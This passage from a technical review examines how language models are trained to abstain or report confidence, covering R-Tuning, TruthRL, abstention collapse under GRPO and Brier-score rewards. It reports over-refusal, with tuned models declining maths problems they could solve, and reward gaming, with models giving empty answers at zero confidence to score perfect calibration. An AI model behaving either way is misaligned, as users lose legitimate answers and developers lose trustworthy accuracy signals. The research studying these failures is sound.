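In their comparison, Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it without retrieved documents on CRAG and three other datasets. On average, the hallucination rate (wrong answers out of all questions) fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but accuracy also fell by more than half, from 22.7% to 9.8%. The next table gives coverage and risk, calculated from their figures, with the untuned model first in each pair.

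| Dataset | Accuracy | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used for tuning) | 30.6% → 14.5% | 79% → 36% | 61% → 60% |
| Natural Questions | 27.7% → 11.7% | 88% → 24% | 68% → 52% |
| HotpotQA | 24.6% → 11.7% | 85% → 20% | 71% → 42% |
| MuSiQue | 7.9% → 1.4% | 85% → 4% | 91% → 60% |
| Average | 22.7% → 9.8% | 84% → 21% | 73% → 54% |

On average, the tuned model was better than chance at choosing which questions to answer. Random withholding at the same coverage would have left risk at 73% and accuracy at about 6%. But more than half of the answers the model still gave were wrong, and on CRAG itself risk hardly changed.

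Poor choices may not be the only reason. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on CRAG's reference answers with no abstentions, its accuracy on CRAG dropped from 30.6% to 24.3%, even though it attempted every question. Fine-tuning evidently made the model's answers less accurate as well, and R-Tuning's abstentions may have hidden some of that loss. With R-Tuning, Llama3.1-8B lost less accuracy than Qwen did, dropping from 32.1% to 19.9%, while its hallucination rate fell from 53.1% to 33.5%.

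Strict labelling cannot easily explain the over-refusal, because this version of R-Tuning used the lenient 256-reply rule. The mixture of known and unknown questions may matter more. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share labelled known. As that share rose, the tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Raising the share therefore reduces over-refusal but increases hallucination, and An and colleagues found no mixture that eliminated both.

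### Adjusting abstention after training

Finding the right mixture by trial and error means training a new model each time. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid this retraining by putting a special marker at the start of every target, one for abstentions and another for answers. The tuned model begins each reply with one of the markers. If the probability it gives to the refusal marker exceeds a threshold, the system inserts that marker and the model goes on to write an abstention. Lowering the threshold produces more abstentions without retraining.

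Jain and colleagues studied kinds of request that a model should decline, such as questions with false premises or about events after its training, rather than sorting questions by whether the model had got them right. In this setting, separate markers for different kinds of request gave finer control than a single marker. When they lowered the thresholds for two of five categories, abstentions in those categories rose from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while wrongful refusals of harmless look-alike requests stayed at about 12%. With a single marker, the same threshold raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 23%.

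A developer could use the same markers with known and unknown labels. But the threshold only changes how readily the model abstains, so if a false answer and a true one get the same score, no threshold will separate them. The model also does not always follow the markers. In one test, it answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal markers and declined after 46 of 323 answer markers.

In the same experiments, training the model to abstain on questions about dates and recent events also raised its abstention rate on TriviaQA from about 0% to 15%. Adding an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer prevented this increase.

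### Whether the boundary transfers to new subjects

R-Tuning can also make a model abstain on very different kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues tested their tuned models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems quite unlike the factual questions in CRAG. With prompting alone, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Most of these problems were well within the model's ability, so it had not learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge in general.

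A fair test of whether the tuning transfers compares the tuned model with the same model simply instructed to abstain when uncertain. An and colleagues made this comparison after tuning on TriviaQA, using the combined score described above.

| Test set | Llama3-8B, instruction only | Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, instruction only | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for tuning) | 48.8 | 74.4 | 63.2 | 75.0 |
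| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| SciQ | 10.4 | 63.5 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| SimpleQA | 23.8 | 25.4 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

The large gains on TriviaQA mostly disappear on other datasets. The exception is Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. With the instruction alone, that model had abstained on very few of the questions where it should have.

CRaFT did no better on this kind of transfer. After tuning on TriviaQA, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.4 on Natural Questions by Zhu and colleagues' measure, barely better than withholding the original model's answers at random. An instruction to abstain scored 5.0. But when they tuned the model on one multiple-choice exam and tested it on another, CRaFT scored 21.4 and the instruction 5.6. So the learned boundary sometimes transfers, perhaps more easily when the format stays the same.

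Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for some of the failures. They distinguish two kinds of error. A model asked where an obscure person was born may name a city that it does not associate with that person. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between the two. To sort LLaMA-3-8B's errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's prediction a great deal, they counted the error as coming from an association.

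They then fine-tuned the model to keep its answers on 1,000 facts it had got right and to abstain on 1,000 errors that did not come from an association. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of errors of this kind but on only 28% of errors that came from an association. It also abstained on 29.5% of the facts it had previously got right, so it was no better than chance at distinguishing association-based errors from correct answers. Training directly on association-based errors raised the abstention rate for them only to 33%.

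This suggests that the model learns to detect when it is recalling nothing about the subject, which is useful for obscure people and places. A false association also involves recall, so the model's internal processing looks much like it does when the model knows the answer. Such errors made up 14% of the model's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular, so users may encounter them often.

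Whether a model abstains can depend as much on the wording of the prompt as on the subject of the question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed that instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero because the model had learned to tie abstention to the instruction.

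Other results are more encouraging. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with rewards instead of fixed targets and found signs that its abstentions carried over to subjects outside its training, including Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give a confidence score instead of abstaining, and combined the two kinds of label that R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U use separately. The model first learned to predict how consistent its answers would be on about 560,000 questions, a step that requires no reference answers. It then learned from graded answers to predict how often it would be right.

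Grading the answers to 1,000 questions gave about 98% of the performance gained from grading the answers to every question. On MMLU, which was not used in training, combining consistency labels with graded answers also did better than training on graded answers alone. The consistency labels probably account for much of that transfer. A model can learn to be less confident in general from a thousand graded questions, but it can hardly learn from them which of its consistent answers on other subjects are false.

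## Rewards that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions

Fine-tuning on known and unknown questions gives a model fixed targets, which go out of date as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training, a grader scores them against reference answers, and each update makes higher-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model knows. But whether the model learns to abstain depends on how the grader scores abstentions, and the usual scoring encourages guessing.

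### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a model that guessed someone's birthday at random would average 1/365 of a point, more than it would get for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that answering is better whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

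Kalai and colleagues use the result to explain why models still hallucinate despite so much work on the problem. If two models are identical except that one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses scores higher on every right-or-wrong test. Developers compare models by such tests, so they have a reason to prefer the model that guesses, and a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh that. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention below a fair answer that contains some hallucination.

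This argument about incentives does not show that any particular model guesses because of them. Wei and colleagues provide more direct evidence. As a comparison for TruthRL, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. On CRAG, without retrieved documents, abstentions fell from 21% to 0.2%. Correct answers rose from 30.6% to 35.3%, but wrong answers rose from 48.1% to 64.5%.

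### Choosing the penalty

The remedy is to make an error cost more than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses λ points and an abstention earns 0. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, so the model should answer only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. To get a chosen threshold t, the developer sets λ = t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues' text lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

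A developer can also raise the threshold by rewarding abstention. If an abstention earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ). I-CALM's 70% threshold comes from such a reward. A penalty of 1 with half a point for abstaining gives a threshold of 75%, the same as a penalty of 3 with nothing for abstaining. These are the same scoring rule on different scales, because halving the second set of scores and adding 0.5 produces the first.

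Some exams have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. A single model can then answer a question when the threshold is 50% and abstain on the same question when it is 90%. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds. If the penalty is unstated, no model can be best overall, because a model that abstains often will do best under a harsh penalty and one that rarely abstains will do best under a mild one.

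The derivation shows what a model should do if it has access to p, but not that training with these scores will produce a model that does it.

### How TruthRL separates an abstention from an error

TruthRL uses the simplest version of the rule, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, so its threshold is 50%. It trains the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each question and compares them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

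Consider a group of just two responses.

| Responses | Right-or-wrong rewards | Advantages | TruthRL rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, error | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Abstention, correct answer | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 0, +1 | −1, +1 |

In the first row, the abstention and the error get equal right-or-wrong rewards, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. TruthRL's rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the error −1. In the second row, both schemes discourage the abstention. Under right-or-wrong rewards, an abstention can score lower than another response but never higher, which explains why abstentions disappear.

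TruthRL gives abstentions a reward of 0, which encourages the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong and discourages it from abstaining on questions it can answer. Wei and colleagues found that during training, abstentions became more common in groups that otherwise contained only errors and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

The next table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B on CRAG with access to retrieved web pages. The abstention and risk columns are calculated from the published figures.

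| Llama3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieval | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and also increased the right ones. The right-or-wrong reward is the most informative comparison, because both models had the same kind of training. TruthRL's model abstained on an additional 24% or so of the questions, with about 4 points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones. Withholding that many of the other model's answers at random would have lowered right answers by about 14 points and wrong ones by only 9.

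TruthRL also avoided much of R-Tuning's over-refusal. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B trained with TruthRL answered an average of 18.6% of questions correctly across the four datasets, nearly twice as many as with R-Tuning, and 12.9% incorrectly, about the same as with R-Tuning. The R-Tuning model declined to answer most of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

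The learned threshold was still imperfect. A model that answered only when it was more than 50% likely to be right would give more right answers than wrong ones. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence, Llama3.1-8B with retrieval answered 15.0% of the questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels marking these questions, like R-Tuning's labels, became outdated as the model learned.

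### Varying the reward for abstaining

In further runs with Llama3.1-8B, Wei and colleagues set the reward for abstaining to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions, and its risk was 32%, 26% and 24%. They concluded that 0 was the best reward because it gave the highest score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted for half a point, a weighting they use elsewhere in the paper, the model trained with +0.5 would come first, with 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. The best reward depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention for the model's users.

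In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied the reward for two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options, kept the penalty for errors at 1 and trained with GRPO.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
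|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

In the first row, the threshold equals the success rate of a random guess among four options, so neither model had anything to gain by abstaining. In the last row, the smaller model abstained on every question, though it should still have answered any that it was more than 65% likely to get right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the smaller model's drop to zero answers is far too large to be chance.

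The opposite failure occurred on Hendrycks MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Before training, Granite 2B abstained on only 0.03% of them. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, although its right answers rose from 46% to 66%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces, so there were almost no abstentions to strengthen.

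Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, but 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 34% for the model that never abstained.

### How training can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, suggest how a sensible scoring rule can train a model to stop answering. They start with a simplified model that first decides whether to answer and, if so, gives its answer.

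Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and let m be the average score it earns by answering, which is p − λ(1 − p). The average reward on the question is then P × m. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = log(P/(1 − P)), and the reward pushes v with a strength of

P(1 − P) × m.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% but about 0.001 when P is 0.1%, which makes the push 250 times weaker. The model learns by trial whether answering gets a higher reward than abstaining, and a model that almost never answers has almost no trials to learn from.

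Developers usually rely on a second force to prevent extreme changes. They penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If v₀ is the original log-odds and β the strength of the penalty, the pull back towards the original model is

P(1 − P) × β(v − v₀).

The same factor appears in the KL divergence, which is averaged over the current model's outputs, so answers the model no longer gives barely count. The two forces therefore vanish together. The penalty for abstaining on every question is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 2.1. At the strength used for TruthRL (β = 0.001), the penalty is about 0.002 points per question, while a single wrong answer loses at least one point.

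This explains only why a model might abstain on questions it should not answer. If the model could adjust v separately for each question, it would still learn to answer the ones it usually gets right. But it uses the same parameters for all questions. In the simplified version, every decision depends on one bounded confidence signal and a common offset, so lowering the offset makes the model less likely to answer, whatever the question.

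Suppose the penalty is 4.5, so that answering beats abstaining only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. Suppose also that the model is 25% likely to be right on four-fifths of its training questions and 95% likely on the rest. Answering earns an average of −3.1 points on the hard questions and +0.7 on the easy ones, so the model should ideally answer only the easy ones. But answering everything earns an average of −2.4, so training pushes the common offset down and the model stops answering both kinds. By the time the errors have stopped, it answers so rarely that neither the reward nor the KL penalty can get it to answer the easy questions again.

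The collapse happens only if answering everything scores worse than abstaining, the questions share a bounded signal, and abstention is an action that the model chooses during training. A developer watching the average reward could easily miss it, because the reward rises from a negative number towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/t after t training steps. The collapse may not be permanent, since the model can still learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, but it learns so little while abstaining that this can take an extremely long time.

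### How normalisation can change the threshold

GRPO adds another problem, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight responses, of which seven abstain and one answers. If the answer earns r points, the average is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8. The answer's advantage is therefore

(r − r/8) ÷ (|r|√7/8) = ±√7, or about ±2.6.

The size of r cancels out, leaving only its sign. An error that should lose 4.5 points now counts as much as a correct answer that earns 1. When answers are rare, training therefore makes them more common on any question the model gets right more than 50% of the time, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a 4.5-point penalty, that threshold should be 82%.

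If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, answering earns −0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. The full penalty pushes it towards abstaining, as intended, when answers are common within each group of samples, but towards answering once they are rarer than about one per group. If the model could treat this question separately, it would settle at roughly one answer per group, so its answering rate would depend on the number of samples per question instead of the penalty.

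Che and colleagues confirmed this effect by exact calculation. They also trained a four-parameter decision layer on top of an unchanged Qwen model, using stored, graded answers. Again, the size of the penalty made no difference when answers were rare. They did not test the effect by training a whole model.

### The experiment on Qwen

The proof does not cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters both to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. Che and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B in three separate runs. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so they could measure the exact probability of answering. The model usually failed on four-fifths of the training questions and was right at least 90% of the time on the rest. They used a training method that does not divide by the standard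 deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

They tracked 500 of the easier questions, which they had kept out of training. The median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet the model had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers forced it to answer and sampled 256 answers to each question, it was right 94% to 97% of the time on average.

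In a control experiment, Che and colleagues repeated the training without the reward signal on the hard questions, keeping the KL penalty on them and everything else the same. The median probability of answering the 500 easier questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs, so the reward on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easier ones. At the end of the original runs, the reward's gradient was zero on a fixed set of test prompts, and the size of the KL penalty's gradient was below 0.000000001. In the control, the size of the reward's gradient was 108.

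A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed by step 10, and the model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering the easier questions was back to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still usually abstained on some of them. The 1.5B model did not recover in 8,000 steps. The 7B run fits the prediction that a collapse can end very late, but one run cannot show how recovery depends on model size.

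The experiment shows that the collapse can happen in a real model, but not how often it happens in practice. Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would earn less reward than always abstaining, and made the model choose between two symbols before writing anything else. They did not test refusals in the model's own words, or any models outside the Qwen family.

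### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues give two main reasons why TruthRL avoided the collapse. First, its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so its intended threshold is already 50%, which is where normalisation would otherwise move it. Second, answering every training question was probably not a losing strategy, since the model could often find the answer in retrieved documents. They add that average reward also rises during a collapse, so a rise in a short run would not rule one out.

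The results from Jha and colleagues fit the second reason well. With no option to abstain, Granite 2B got 46.8% of the medical questions right, so answering everything would score −0.06 points on average. The model collapsed into abstention only when the reward for abstaining was higher than that, at 0 and +0.3. Qwen 4B got 67.5% right, so answering everything would score 0.35 on average. That was always better than abstaining on everything, and the model never abstained on more than 41% of the questions.

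TruthRL's own results fit Che and colleagues' account less well. With retrieval, Llama3.1-8B trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly everything and got 60.3% right, an average of +0.21 under TruthRL's scoring. As their account supposes, answering everything therefore scored higher than abstaining in the main run, where abstaining scored 0. But it scored lower than abstaining in the run that gave 0.5 for abstaining, and the model still answered two-thirds of the questions there. Without retrieval, the model that answered everything got only 42.8% right, an average of −0.14, which is below the 0 for abstaining, yet the model trained with TruthRL still answered 38.7% of questions correctly.

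These averages come from test questions, and the training questions may have been easier. Still, they suggest that unprofitable questions alone are not enough to cause a collapse, which fits the theory, because it also requires two other conditions. How the models decide may also matter. TruthRL's models reason in writing before they answer or abstain, so they may tell questions apart better than a model that must decide with its first symbol.

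One version of TruthRL did produce a model that abstained on about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. In that version, Wei and colleagues had replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based grader, and they attribute the result to the poorer training signal. The theory suggests a more specific explanation, which they did not test. A strict grader may reject correct answers because of their wording, so abstaining would earn more reward on average than answering, even when the model knows the answer.

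### Adjusting the advantage of abstentions

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to improve on TruthRL by adapting the value of an abstention to the difficulty of each question. For each group of responses, their method calculates p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right, and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention in the group. This term is +1 if all the attempts are wrong, 0 if half are right and −1 if all are right.

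For example, if one of eight responses is right, three are wrong and four abstain, TruthRL's rewards give each abstention an advantage of 0.38 and the right answer 1.89. Here p̂ is 25%, so TIAR adds 0.5 to each abstention's advantage, raising it to 0.88, and leaves the right answer's at 1.89. If the researchers had instead added 0.5 to each abstention's reward, the group's average reward would have risen and the right answer's advantage would have dropped to 1.26, so the model would have learned less from a rare success on a hard question. When they tried this simpler version, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than TruthRL's.

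TIAR does not change the threshold. Under TruthRL, an abstention already has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and a negative advantage when right answers outnumber wrong ones. TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as this advantage, so it only increases the advantage's magnitude.

The measured gains were small. Pan and colleagues tested both methods on AbstentionBench, which mixes questions a model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. With Llama3.1-8B, TIAR had a better F1 score on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24. The F1 score is higher when a model abstains on more of the questions it should and fewer of those it should answer. Both results come from a single training run and are close to what chance would produce.

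TIAR also does not solve the problem that Che and colleagues identified, though it was not meant to. When every response in a group abstains, there are no attempts to calculate p̂ from, so TIAR makes no change and every advantage is zero. If a model answers one time in a thousand, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. In the remaining groups, TIAR adjusts only the abstentions, and a small adjustment to a response that already has a probability of 99.9% changes very little. Before abstention becomes this common, TIAR could speed up a collapse, because it increases the pressure to abstain on hard questions.

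A developer could instead discard groups in which every response abstains and keep sampling until one contains an answer, but at the same answering rate this would take about 125 groups. Che and colleagues prove that the reward's average effect on training, per sampled response, is exactly the same as without discarding. Their remedy removes the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence score, and the system applies a threshold to that score only when it is in use.

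## Training hedges and confidence statements against outcomes

A developer can train a model's stated confidence without assuming that it is accurate. The model answers every question and reports a number c between 0 and 1 as the chance that its answer is right. A grader compares the answer with a reference answer, and the reward depends on both the grade and c.

### Scoring a reported probability

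The usual reward is a version of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

1 − (Y − c)².

If DeepSeek-V3 had given one of its wrong dates for Kalai's birthday with 90% confidence, it would have scored 0.19. With 5% confidence, it would have scored 0.9975.

When the true chance of being right is p, the score averages

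1 − p(1 − p) − (p − c)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so a model gets the highest average score by reporting its actual chance of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it reports 30% and 0.54 if it reports 80%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The middle term can reward worse answers, because the model can also change p, its chance of being right. If the model reports p accurately, the term averages 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 50%. A 30% chance of being right scores 0.79, a 10% chance scores 0.91, and an answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0%, scores 1. On any question that it gets right less than half the time, the model can therefore gain by answering worse and reporting the lower chance accurately.

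In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of its test questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

The repair is to pay α extra points for a correct answer. With accurate reports, the average score becomes

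1 + (α − 1)p + p².

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With a weight of 1 or more, a model always earns a higher average score when it is more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this for a weight of 1, which they used in training. Che and colleagues call for a weight above 1, because at exactly 1 the model has little incentive to improve on questions it almost never gets right. Raising its chance of being right from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001 points to the average score at a weight of 1, compared with 0.0101 at a weight of 2.

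A weight of 0.5 is too low. In the table, an answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct scores lower than a deliberate failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested an equivalent reward on Qwen2.5-3B, using questions from which they had removed some of the source passages. Accuracy was 9.6% on the hard questions and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With a weight of 1, accuracy was about the same as with the correctness reward.

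The flaw does not always appear. The low weight reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but made hardly any difference on another, even for hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time.

Adding a reward for correctness does not fix every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, so the loss for a confident error has no limit. When p, the chance of being right, is close enough to zero, a small increase in p lowers the expected score by more than a fixed reward for correctness can add, however large that reward is. Damani and colleagues tested this in a small guessing game where a model could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Trained with the logarithmic score plus a correctness reward, the model gave the invalid answer almost every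 time. With the Brier score instead, it guessed right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, though, the model trained with the logarithmic score kept most of its accuracy, so here too an incentive to answer wrongly did not always lead the model to do so.

### One report in place of many penalties

This reward is closely related to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the developer draws a random threshold t after the model reports confidence c. If c is above t, the answer earns 1 point if right and loses t/(1 − t) points if wrong. Otherwise, it counts as an abstention and earns 0. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds this way never gives the model a reason to misreport its confidence or deliberately give worse answers.

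If the developer draws each threshold t with a frequency proportional to 1 − t, so that low thresholds come up more often, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² on average and a wrong one scores −c². Apart from a constant, that is the Brier score with a correctness weight of 1. Training the model to report a single confidence therefore has the same effect as training it on the exam with every penalty, and the developer can choose the threshold afterwards.

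### Training stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples, both from another third and neither from the rest, so the model often lacked what it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then analyzed what might be wrong with the answer, and finally stated its confidence. The researchers used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that can distort penalties.

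The table compares RLCR with two alternatives. One is the same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and then asked for its confidence. The other adds a separate 7B model to judge that model's answers, after training on graded examples of them.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
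| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, and these confidences were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model trained with RLCR used the whole range of confidences, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was less than one point lower.

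Training on mathematics instead reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. In this case, however, the separate judge was equally well calibrated and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for the model's own confidence. Training a model to report its own confidence is thus not reliably better than training a separate judge, which fits the earlier evidence that models have little private information about their own correctness.

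Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In another run, Damani and colleagues started from the right-or-wrong model and applied the Brier score only to the text after the answer, so that training could not make the answers worse. Accuracy stayed at 62% and calibration error was low, at 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The confidences matched the overall success rate but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They also trained a model that earned half a point for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31, probably because that reward trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold.

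Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, with a large average error of 0.21. On other datasets, the model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to one question with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The improvement also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

A low calibration error on a new dataset can be luck. The right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it reported 85% to 100% confidence on every question and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

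### The repair on questions that had caused a collapse

Che and colleagues tried the fix on the mixture of hard and easy questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B had stopped answering. During training, they made the model answer every question and set the correctness weight to 2. They applied a threshold of 82% only afterwards. Over three runs, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error, (Y − c)², fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model gave 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a squared error of 0.05.

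In these runs, a linear probe estimated the model's confidence from its activations at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer, so every answer to a given question received the same confidence score. The runs show that removing abstention from training prevents the collapse. They do not show whether confidence stated in words would work as well on such a mixture, and Che and colleagues cite evidence that stated confidence follows commitment more closely than correctness.

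They also found that the reward must vary across the whole range of confidence, even if the developer cares about only one threshold. In a simulation with a 75% threshold, they gave every confidence report below it the same score. The learned confidence on doubtful questions drifted down to 74.99% and stopped there, because going lower did not change the score.

### Tying words to measured accuracy

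Models more often hedge in words, such as "probably" or "I think". A developer can estimate how often answers containing such a phrase are right by grading a sample of them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this approach alongside two others, in which people assign a number to each phrase or a second language model infers one from the context.

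*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers from five open-weight models that had received no instruction to hedge. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones 60%. The hedges carried some information, but too little to select answers by, since three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge and a three-level score for the wording had an AUROC of only 0.56.

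They also asked each of their 142 questions with the crucial detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" replaced a question about Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. A reader could not have told from the wording that a model had guessed the missing detail.

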